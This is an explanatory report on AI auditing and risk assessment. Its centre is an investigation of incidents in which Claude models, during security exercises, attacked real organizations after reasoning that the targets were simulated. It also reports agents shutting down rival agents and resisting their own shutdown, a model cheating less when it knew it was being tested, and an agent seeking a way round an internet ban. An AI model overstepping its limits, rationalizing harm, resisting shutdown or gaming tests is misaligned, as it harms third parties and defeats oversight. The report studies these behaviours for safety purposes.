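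They then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. An earlier automated search had found prompts that cause this, but none that make the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5 percent of the numbers adjusted, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviors, which matches the search.

This is encouraging evidence that a method developed on planted flaws can also detect natural ones, but it covers very few behaviors, and Kane and colleagues haven't established the method's error rates. An auditor also has to suspect a behavior before writing examples of it, and a positive result doesn't show which situations trigger the behavior.

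### Bad aims and poor judgment

Most auditing games test for bad aims, such as sabotage or a secret loyalty, and few test for poor judgment. Some planted behaviors do resemble poor judgment, however. One AuditBench model agrees with users even when they are wrong. Two of Kane and colleagues' models endorse fallacious arguments or recommend quick fixes that cause long-term harm.

The invoice agent's duplicate payment differs from the planted flaws because it looks like an honest mistake, with no motive to uncover or secret to confess. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage disguised as honest mistakes to be much harder to detect than the kind they planted. Auditors might have to measure average performance over many tasks instead of looking for incriminating transcripts, and Anthropic's automated auditors have not measured it effectively. Genuine mistakes are difficult to detect for the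 same reason.

To adapt the auditing game to this problem, a company could train some copies of its invoice agent to treat every unfamiliar invoice number as a new debt and others to compare each invoice with earlier ones. Auditors would then examine all the copies without knowing which is which. They would need to test the copies on corrected invoices, and they would have to think of this themselves, because telling them what to look for would make the game much easier than a real audit.

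## An investigation of four incidents in which Claude's reasoning failed

After a real failure, unlike in an auditing game, nobody can tell investigators whether they have correctly explained the agent's behavior. Anthropic faced this difficulty in the summer of 2026, when it discovered that Claude models had attacked real organizations during security exercises. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used four methods to work out what had gone wrong in the models' reasoning.

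### What the models did

The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, which developers use to measure a model's hacking skills. The model has to break into a fictional organization's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information, called the flag. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises, and the models ran without the filters that block such activity in Anthropic's products. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models could attack.

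| Model | What happened in the exercise | What the model did to real systems | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document led it to a public software repository | Published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated organization's system | It recognized a real company's name |
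| Claude Opus 4.7 | Its fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Downloaded the company's user data and deleted records | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target and couldn't quit | Took over an unrelated organization's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |

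Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, which brought the total to seven. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond its exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done.

Anthropic started looking for such cases in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. A search of 141,006 runs found three incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, the Opus 4.6 incident from January, in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other case as serious.

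### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) blamed the incidents mostly on the setup. It said Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise, a belief the paper called arguably reasonable. The main evidence that Claude believed this was its chain of thought, in which it repeatedly called the internet a simulation.

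A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified two faults in the models themselves, but left open whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real. In September, Anthropic withdrew the July claim. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and that it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly.

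The September assessment calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is doing. Recklessness means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. A model can have one fault without the other. If it correctly estimates a 20 percent chance that its target is a real company and attacks anyway, it is reckless but not biased.

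### Four methods and their limits

The researchers relied most on reading the models' actions and chains of thought. The hint experiments showed that models don't always write down what influences them, so Anthropic calls this method useful but imperfect.

They also asked follow-up questions by cutting a transcript off at some point, inserting a question from a person, and reading the model's reply. The wording affected the reply. For example, "What's going on?" often produced a different answer from "Are you connected to the real internet?" The replies may also have the same bias as the original reasoning.

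The third method was resampling. The researchers returned to one point in a transcript, edited the evidence or the model's own reasoning, and let the model continue many times. Another language model judged whether it still took the harmful action. In longer continuations, Claude also made up the replies from outside systems. Resampling can test a stated reason. If a model attacks because it thinks its target is simulated, it should attack less often when the target looks real:

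**effect of the evidence = P(attack | target looks real) − P(attack | target looks simulated)**

A result well below zero would support the stated reason, while a result near zero would count against it. But edited transcripts don't perfectly reproduce the original situation. They also keep everything before the edit, so the model may just be continuing its earlier misbehavior.

For the fourth method, the researchers read the models' activations with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and the template lens (T-lens). For a word such as "perhaps", the T-lens averages the activations that come just before that word in a large collection of text, then measures how closely a new activation resembles that average. A high score for "perhaps" while the model is writing "this is a simulation" could be a sign of unexpressed doubt. But NLAs can produce made-up details, and the T-lens gives only a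 score for a single word.

Anthropic says it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is surprising, given that the July mistake came from taking a chain of thought at face value. According to the assessment, its most reliable results are comparisons between conditions, such as those from resampling. The researchers couldn't check every judgment by the grading models, and a grader that is too strict or too lenient distorts a comparison less than it distorts a single percentage.

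### How Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence

At action 81 of 1,881, Mythos 5 encountered the repository's defenses against automated sign-ups and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it wrote that uploading the package to the real repository would be an attack and not acceptable. It then decided that it was probably in a simulation. According to Anthropic's July report, it gave two reasons: it didn't recognize the organizations vouching for the security of its connections, although these organizations were genuine, and it took the year shown on the systems, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment. When security scanners later installed its package, it described them as scripted actors.

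To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that the system was real, the researchers showed each result it had received to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified the evidence as real in only 1 percent of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72 percent and didn't address the question in the other 27 percent.

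The gap between 79 and 1 percent somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the researchers asked the copies a direct question, whereas Mythos 5 was working on a task and commented only when it chose to. But the 72 percent can't be explained by Mythos 5 choosing not to comment.

A better defense of Mythos 5 is that it had information the copies lacked. Its instructions said there was no internet access, and, as the July report pointed out, exercises of this kind often include realistic details. Suppose a model therefore starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the internet is real, and each new sign is three times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After n independent signs, the odds are:

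**3ⁿ / 99**

Five signs would bring the odds to about 2.5 to 1 in favor of the real internet. If the simulation were very realistic, each sign would count for less, and the model would need more of them. But evidence of this kind should never make a model more confident that the internet is fake.

Mythos 5 became less likely to recognize the possible consequences of its actions as it got closer to publishing the package. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked it whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88 percent of its answers. The figure had dropped to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It then jumped to about 40 percent after the software condensed the earlier transcript to save space, which suggests that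 the answers depended on how the preceding text presented the situation.

Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27 percent of the time when the question came as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, and 13 percent of the time otherwise. It was slightly less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action, at 13 percent compared with 17 percent. Anthropic describes both effects as small.

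When Mythos 5 did admit harm was possible, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. When challenged, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1 and 2 percent.

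Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of what the model believes. This assumes that the model has a settled belief. The model may instead form a new estimate for each question, influenced by the wording, in which case the answers are unreliable but not necessarily dishonest. Anthropic acknowledges that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

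### Evidence that changed the words but not the actions

Resampling avoids some of this difficulty, because it measures what the model does. The researchers resampled from action 58, when Mythos 5 was exploring the systems it could reach, and action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. They added details that made the systems look either more real or more fake, then let the model continue for five turns.

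At action 67, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns when there were added signs of a real system, up from about 11 percent. But it took actions outside the exercise in about 45 percent of reruns whether the added details looked real or fake. At action 58, it took such actions in 74 to 89 percent of reruns, and the evidence did not clearly affect the rate. In one rerun, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real repository or "a very complete simulation", and that it would proceed either way.

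The stated belief may have had no influence on the action, or Mythos 5 may have been willing to stop only when it was nearly certain that the target was real. A further experiment favors the second explanation. When the researchers added a line stating unambiguously that the model had reached a live system on the public internet, it never published the package by the original route, but in 22 percent of these reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish it.

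Requiring near certainty is still reckless. A demolition crew that thinks a building is probably empty has to check before knocking it down, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real. In five places it reasoned that its next step would work either way. None of these steps was harmful, so they are weak evidence of how it approached the harmful steps.

The researchers also suspected that Mythos 5 kept going partly because it had already started. They inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, at different distances from the point where the model would act:

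| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The instruction was equally clear each time and was still in the model's input after three turns, but its effect weakened as the model's own activity accumulated after it. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the internal research model and Opus 4.7. For the invoice company, a rule at the top of a long transcript may therefore have much less influence than the same rule immediately before a payment.

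### What the activations suggest

Mythos 5 may have had doubts about the simulation that it didn't express. Its chain of thought explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these, or 19 percent, NLA descriptions of its activations indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text didn't question the simulation. T-lens scores for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were also elevated more often in sentences that called the environment simulated (11.6 percent of positions) than in a matched set of other sentences (8.2 percent).

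Anthropic says these results are inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggest a mismatch between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal state. The T-lens difference is 3.4 percentage points, and a resemblance to the activation before "perhaps" could have causes other than doubt about the internet. The assessment doesn't compare the 44 actions with a control group, so we can't easily tell how often NLA descriptions would call something real anyway. The word "real" is also ambiguous, since one description mentioned that a "real" payment page had loaded, which might mean only that the page worked.

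The researchers also looked for signs that the model was rationalizing. They read each follow-up answer with the NLA five times and counted a signal only if it appeared in at least three readings. Of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated and its actions harmless, 103 (4 percent) showed such signs by this standard. One NLA description of the model was "building a justification for continuing".

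Anthropic suggests that the description may just summarize the text Mythos 5 was writing, without revealing a hidden motive. In these answers, the model was arguing that its situation was simulated, and it would probably have continued with the task afterward. Changing the activations and observing the model's behavior would be a stronger test, but the assessment relies on reading the activations.

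### A model that tested its environment

The internal research model, which Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5, took the question more seriously. After its target shut down, it spent roughly 50,000 tokens running tests and considering whether the internet was real. The evidence was mixed. Some security certificates exactly matched genuine ones, but a well-known public storage location was missing, and some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet and that nearby systems were targets for other contestants.

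During the run, the model classified 31 percent of the evidence as signs of the real internet, 38 percent as signs of a simulation, and 24 percent as ambiguous. A separate copy of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, classified 66 percent as signs of the real internet. This gap is much smaller than Mythos 5's, partly because the comparison covers only the period when the model was actively considering the question. When the researchers reran that period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time.

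The model eventually recognized a real company's name and stopped. In July, Anthropic had treated this as a reason for cautious optimism, since the newest of the three models was the only one to stop by itself. Resampling weakened that argument, because when the researchers restarted the model at the same point and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5 percent of reruns.

It might still have stopped later. If the chance of stopping were 5.5 percent in every block of ten actions, independently, the chance that the model was still going after k blocks would be:

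**(1 − 0.055)ᵏ**

After 40 blocks, or 400 actions, this is about 10 percent. But if the same misreading drove every decision, the chances would not be independent, and the model could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

The researchers also wrote the beginning of the model's next piece of reasoning for it. The model backed off every time when they wrote that the environment was real, never when they wrote that it was simulated, and 14 percent of the time when they wrote a neutral beginning. The model's written conclusion therefore strongly affected its actions, which makes the bias in how it reached that conclusion more important.

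Pressure to finish the task also contributed. When the researchers gave the model unambiguous evidence that a system was real, it left that system alone but always searched for another target that might be simulated. When they instead gave it a command to end an impossible task without penalty, in every rerun it used the command within four turns of discovering that its target was down.

When asked whether its reasoning had been biased, the internal model agreed at least partly every time and fully 60 percent of the time. The question told the model that it had explained away signs that the situation was real, so it may sometimes have agreed only because the question was leading. NLA readings showed possible rationalization in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack a real target but then continued. They showed no reliable sign of it in answers where the model acknowledged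 that the targets were real and stopped. That comparison makes the result a little more convincing than the one for Mythos 5, but it still rests on only ten answers.

### A model that assumed it had permission

In its chain of thought, Opus 4.7 described its target website as real and the people in the site's database as real users. When asked follow-up questions, it said 89 percent of the time that the company was real, but it also said 75 percent of the time that it had authorization. It usually guessed that the company had made an arrangement with the organizers.

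Like the invoice agent, Opus 4.7 reasoned that any system that the exercise network can reach and that has the target's name is part of the exercise, that this system met both conditions, and that it was therefore part of the exercise. The conclusion follows, but Opus 4.7 had no good evidence for the first premise. When the researchers reran key moments, it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5 percent of reruns. When they asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, Opus 4.7 always conceded that it didn't have permission.

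If the assumption about permission was driving the attack, evidence against it should have made a difference, while more evidence that the company was real should not. Resampling produced this pattern:

| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to bypass access controls or scanned the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| Added a registration record for a long-established business | 50.0% | 16.7% |
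| Added a notice on the system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| Added a message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

The written reasoning therefore seems to be a fairly faithful account of an unsound decision. This also suggests a more specific remedy than for Mythos 5, because clearly stating which systems were off limits would probably have prevented most of the damage. Anthropic now asks outside testers to put such limits in every prompt, and to phrase them as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

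The early version of Opus 4.6 also assumed that it was attacking systems within the exercise. It never called its environment simulated, and it raised the possibility that a target belonged to an unrelated party in only 1 percent of its reasoning passages. But it tried to abandon the task as soon as it had cut off its target, and seven more times after that. A fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from quitting. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident, but has investigated it in less depth than the other three.

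### What the audits had missed

Anthropic audits its models before release, but it had never tested them on a security exercise that showed signs of being both simulated and real and could not be solved within its limits. The company had already reported milder cases of both faults. For example, Claude Fable 5 had rationalized price-fixing in a business test after calling it unethical.

The researchers have since built simulated versions of the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent and 33 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The rates therefore don't show how often the models would harm real people. The automated tester also tries to provoke bad behavior, which probably raises the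 rates.

Anthropic could not attribute the biased reasoning to any one cause. Many training tasks take place in simulations, which may have contributed by leading models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 percent of its reinforcement learning episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest behavior by claiming that a website or application was fake. This became less common as training continued, so training doesn't seem to have consistently rewarded it.

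A decision about training may also have contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practiced on impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. It released the other version, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now calls leaving the practice out a mistake. Researchers later gave a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, that copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Both had started from a version that averaged about 5.2. The result supports Anthropic's explanation, but it comes from one pair of training runs, and a model assigned the scores.

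### Outside investigations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated a separate incident from July, in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

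Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation for AISI. They found that Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5. These findings independently support Anthropic's diagnosis of the model, but not its account of the four earlier incidents. Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it.

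According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organizations disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognize that they are being tested. Simulated reruns cannot easily separate these explanations.

METR agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to establish what "motives" drove the misbehavior and how training and deployment produced them. As of late November, METR's list of publications contained no report on these incidents, so it is not yet known whether METR agrees with Anthropic. METR's October *Review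 of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on an August report by Anthropic and was not part of the investigation.

Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check Anthropic's interpretation of the model's chain of thought. Repeating the resampling requires access to the model, and checking the NLA and T-lens results requires access to its activations.

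## How developers and outside reviewers judge systems in use

About two weeks after disclosing the first three incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which combines test results, experience with earlier models, monitoring and readings of activations into one argument about models in use. The argument applies to the situation as of July 15, 2026, and mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

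### The risk that Anthropic estimates

The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment as a property of a computation inside the model. Under this definition, a computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The definition includes cases where that understanding might require interpretability tools that don't exist yet.

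The report covers eight ways misaligned computations could contribute to a catastrophe. They include sabotaging safety research, corrupting the training of future models, escaping the company's control and undermining decisions within major governments. According to Mowshowitz, the report excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, so it wouldn't cover the duplicate payment of 1041-R.

Anthropic then divides the risk into three parts. Known misalignment is the kind it has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, which means that it appears across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, which means that it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. The risk from each kind is a product:

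**risk = P × H × U**

P is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that nobody prevents. The report rates these quantities in words:

| Kind of misalignment | P | H | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
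| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with H (Claim 4) | Low when combined with P (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Mowshowitz describes the division and the multiplication as accounting identities because they are true by definition. The argument's form is therefore hard to fault, and its strength depends on the evidence for each rating.

### Whether a model could hide its intentions

Much of the table depends on Claim 1, which is not listed there. The claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the methods Anthropic uses to oversee them. The evidence is that models did badly in tests of reasoning without writing it down, keeping relevant matters out of their chain of thought, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively.

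Several other claims treat the lack of any sign of severe misalignment as evidence that there is none, which is reasonable only if Anthropic would probably have seen a sign. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is severely misaligned. Suppose also that Anthropic would notice 95 percent of the time if the model couldn't hide it, but only 20 percent of the time if it could. If Anthropic notices nothing, the chance of misalignment becomes:

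**if the model can't hide it: (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.6 percent**

**if the model can hide it: (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8.2 percent**

Even a 10 percent chance that Claim 1 is false would bring the overall figure to about 1.4 percent, more than twice the figure for a model that can't hide anything. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail without Claim 1, and it lists as a limitation of the analysis that the model may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

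Testing for these capabilities is difficult because a model that had them might hide them during the test. They may also grow quickly. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that GPT-6 Astra can solve fairly long math problems without writing any reasoning. Although GPT-6 Astra is another company's model, this estimate suggests that Claim 1 will need frequent retesting.

### From known faults to unknown ones

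Anthropic knows of many examples of misalignment. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), describes one in which Anthropic accidentally gave several Mythos 5 agents the same files, tools and usage quota while they worked on math problems. Agents shut down others that were using the shared resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Claim 2 is that the expected harm from such behavior is low, mainly because the models seem to be trying too hard to finish a task rather than pursuing an aim of their own. The attacks during security exercises fit this description, although they did harm real organizations.

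Four lines of evidence support Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely:

1. Anthropic hasn't seen it in earlier Claude models, which had similar training.
2. When Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned, their behavior was easy to recognize.
3. The training of Mythos 5 and Model 2 probably didn't produce it.
4. Tests of the two models' alignment didn't find it.

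Anthropic describes what each line of evidence shows as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes from all four that such misalignment is "very unlikely". This step is reasonable if the lines are independent. Suppose the odds of misalignment start at 1 to 4 and each line of evidence is three times as likely to turn up for a sound model as for a misaligned one. Four independent lines would lower the odds to 1 to 324. But if all four rested on the assumption that Anthropic would have noticed bad behavior, they would count as little more than one line, which would lower the odds only to about 1 to 12. The lines are probably partly independent, since the evidence about training doesn't depend entirely on noticing bad behavior.

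An Anthropic experiment shows how the fourth line could mislead. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means. It often cheated on impossible coding tasks, but significantly less when the researchers presented the tasks as a test for cheating. In those cases it often wrote that passing the test meant not cheating. Before this training, presenting the tasks that way made no significant difference to how often the model cheated. The trained model still looked well aligned in situations without a score or a grader. A review written by Claude and included in the report raises the related concern that training may have fitted the models to Anthropic's tests.

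Claim 4 is about misalignment that appears only in particular situations. Anthropic is less confident about this claim because testers have fewer chances to see such behavior. Mowshowitz finds the distinction between this and pervasive misalignment less reassuring than Anthropic does, because the situation could be one in which the model is confident that nobody is testing it.

According to Claim 5, Anthropic would probably prevent most of the harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. For the threats it could reverse, the argument has four steps: a model would have to make many attempts, many of these would happen where Anthropic is looking, Anthropic would notice at least one, and it would then respond effectively. If each step had a 90 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 66 percent (0.9⁴). Mowshowitz doubts the third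 step, because Anthropic found the intrusions in its security exercises only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

Claim 6, on unknown pervasive misalignment, is weaker. Anthropic says only that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm. Mowshowitz rejects even that, arguing that a company that had missed such a widespread fault would struggle to contain it. Claims 7 and 8 are that the eight pathways cover the main dangers and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low. Anthropic thinks the whole argument probably still justifies a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

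### What interpretability and proof contribute

Anthropic defines misalignment by what happens inside the model, but most of its evidence concerns what models do and write. Interpretability mainly helps test whether that evidence is reliable. Mowshowitz finds some reassurance in NLA readings, which might expose a model that behaved well only when it recognized a test.

NLA descriptions can also contradict a model's own account of what it is doing. In an example from the report, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get data from a web page even though its rules forbade internet access. Its written reasoning described one attempt as a harmless check of the connection. The Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that, according to Anthropic, the NLA reading showed the agent was deliberately looking for a way around the restriction. The agent's actions supported that reading, which makes the evidence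 stronger than an NLA description alone.

Without these readings, Anthropic could still make all eight claims, but Claim 1 would lose one of its few checks that don't rely on the model's own words. The overall rating would probably not change. Anthropic plans to give interpretability a larger role in its assessments of Claude's behavior by the time its models can greatly speed up AI research.

No heading in the misalignment argument mentions formal verification, and today's verifiers couldn't prove any of the eight claims. A proof that Mythos 5 contains no misaligned computation would need a mathematical definition of what a reasonable person would find objectionable. Proofs could still support parts of Claim 5. For example, engineers could try to prove that a test environment's network settings block every outside address. Blocking those addresses would have prevented the intrusions, but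 the proof wouldn't show anything about how Claude reasons.

### METR agrees, but for different reasons

METR published a review of the misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe in July was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

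That last criticism is the most serious, because a method that would produce a rating of "low" whether the risk was low or high provides no evidence about the risk. Limited capability does provide evidence, but an argument based on it would have to be made again for each new model, since the new model may be more capable. An argument that a model isn't inclined to cause harm could still hold if its abilities increased.

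Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic and says they didn't affect its conclusions.

METR had reached a similar verdict when it reviewed a pilot report from 2025. It agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a low risk of catastrophic sabotage, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were limited. But it thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious.

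In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

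METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, and disagreed with Anthropic more sharply. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold, which Anthropic sets at the point where automated research doubles the pace of AI progress.

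### OpenAI's test of general behavior

OpenAI has a test that is closer to everyday use. It measures how consistently models follow the Model Spec, the company's description of how they should behave, including their tone and general approach to users. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports these rates:

| Model | Compliance with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
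| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

All of these models are older than the GPT-6 series. Compliance has generally improved, though GPT-5.4 Thinking scored slightly below GPT-5 Thinking. The test aims to cover the document's full range of goals, so a score of 87 percent doesn't mean that 13 percent of ordinary replies violate the document.

The test complements OpenAI's more specific checks for safety and capability. Unlike Anthropic's argument, it produces numbers that people can compare across models, but they don't measure risk. A model could follow the Model Spec in 99 percent of cases and do something disastrous in the remaining 1 percent.

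### Should the evidence be public?

Readers of these assessments have to take a lot on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too general and imprecise to prove or disprove. She works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity. An auditor can check little in a claim such as "the risk of catastrophe is low", but could disprove a false claim about how often a model attacked real systems in a stated set of tests.

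Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence of the second kind and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy safety practices that work, which is hard to arrange privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists who don't profit from faster AI development could join the debate. Publication would also let people judge the evaluators, so a company would gain less by hiring a friendly one.

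Outside evaluators often depend heavily on the company they are evaluating. METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research. It relied mainly on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

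Developers have reasons for keeping some evidence private. In February, Anthropic said that it redacts text that would make misuse easier or reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. It shows the redacted text to its own staff and to some outside reviewers. In November, it added that the information could speed up other AI developers. Withholding information for this reason protects Anthropic's commercial position, but people who worry about the pace of AI development also have reason to accept it.

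METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic's November redactions removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure what to make of it. This supports Cotra's case, because the more ambiguous the evidence is, the more a reader who can't see it depends on METR's judgment. METR did publish a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

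Greater access therefore didn't give the public a clearer view. The October review was published without redactions but was based on a single document, while the November assessment drew on extensive internal data that readers mostly can't see. Even in October, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. When METR investigated an OpenAI incident, it described its methods publicly but didn't publish its prompts or code.

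Members of Congress have asked for some of the same evidence. In a letter published by his office, US Representative Greg Casar complained that Anthropic hadn't fully answered questions about the security exercises, including what the models' reasoning showed and whether the three known incidents were the only ones. Only Anthropic had the transcripts, so nobody outside the company could have found the fourth incident.

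### Catastrophes and ordinary mistakes

Anthropic's report and METR's review assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The invoice company wants to know whether its agent reads emails correctly. The answer to one question can be reassuring when the answer to the other is not.

In June, before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, but it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about how to measure success and which information to prioritize. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

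These weaknesses are mildly reassuring about catastrophic risk, because a model that misjudges which information matters is less able to carry out a long and complicated plan. But they are a problem for a company that relies on the model's judgment. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the model's capabilities were limited, which gives the company no reason to expect sound decisions about invoices.

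The two questions also differ in how much harm they concern. If the agent wrongly paid 500 invoices a year, averaging $8,000 each, the company would lose $4 million a year unless it recovered the money. That loss could ruin a small business without changing Anthropic's estimate of catastrophic risk.

Unsound reasoning can still affect that estimate. Anthropic raised the rating because of its security incidents, and it classifies the "motivated reasoning" behind them as an alignment problem. An agent that explained away a supplier's email in the same way might have the same fault, but a review of catastrophic risk would have little reason to look for it there.
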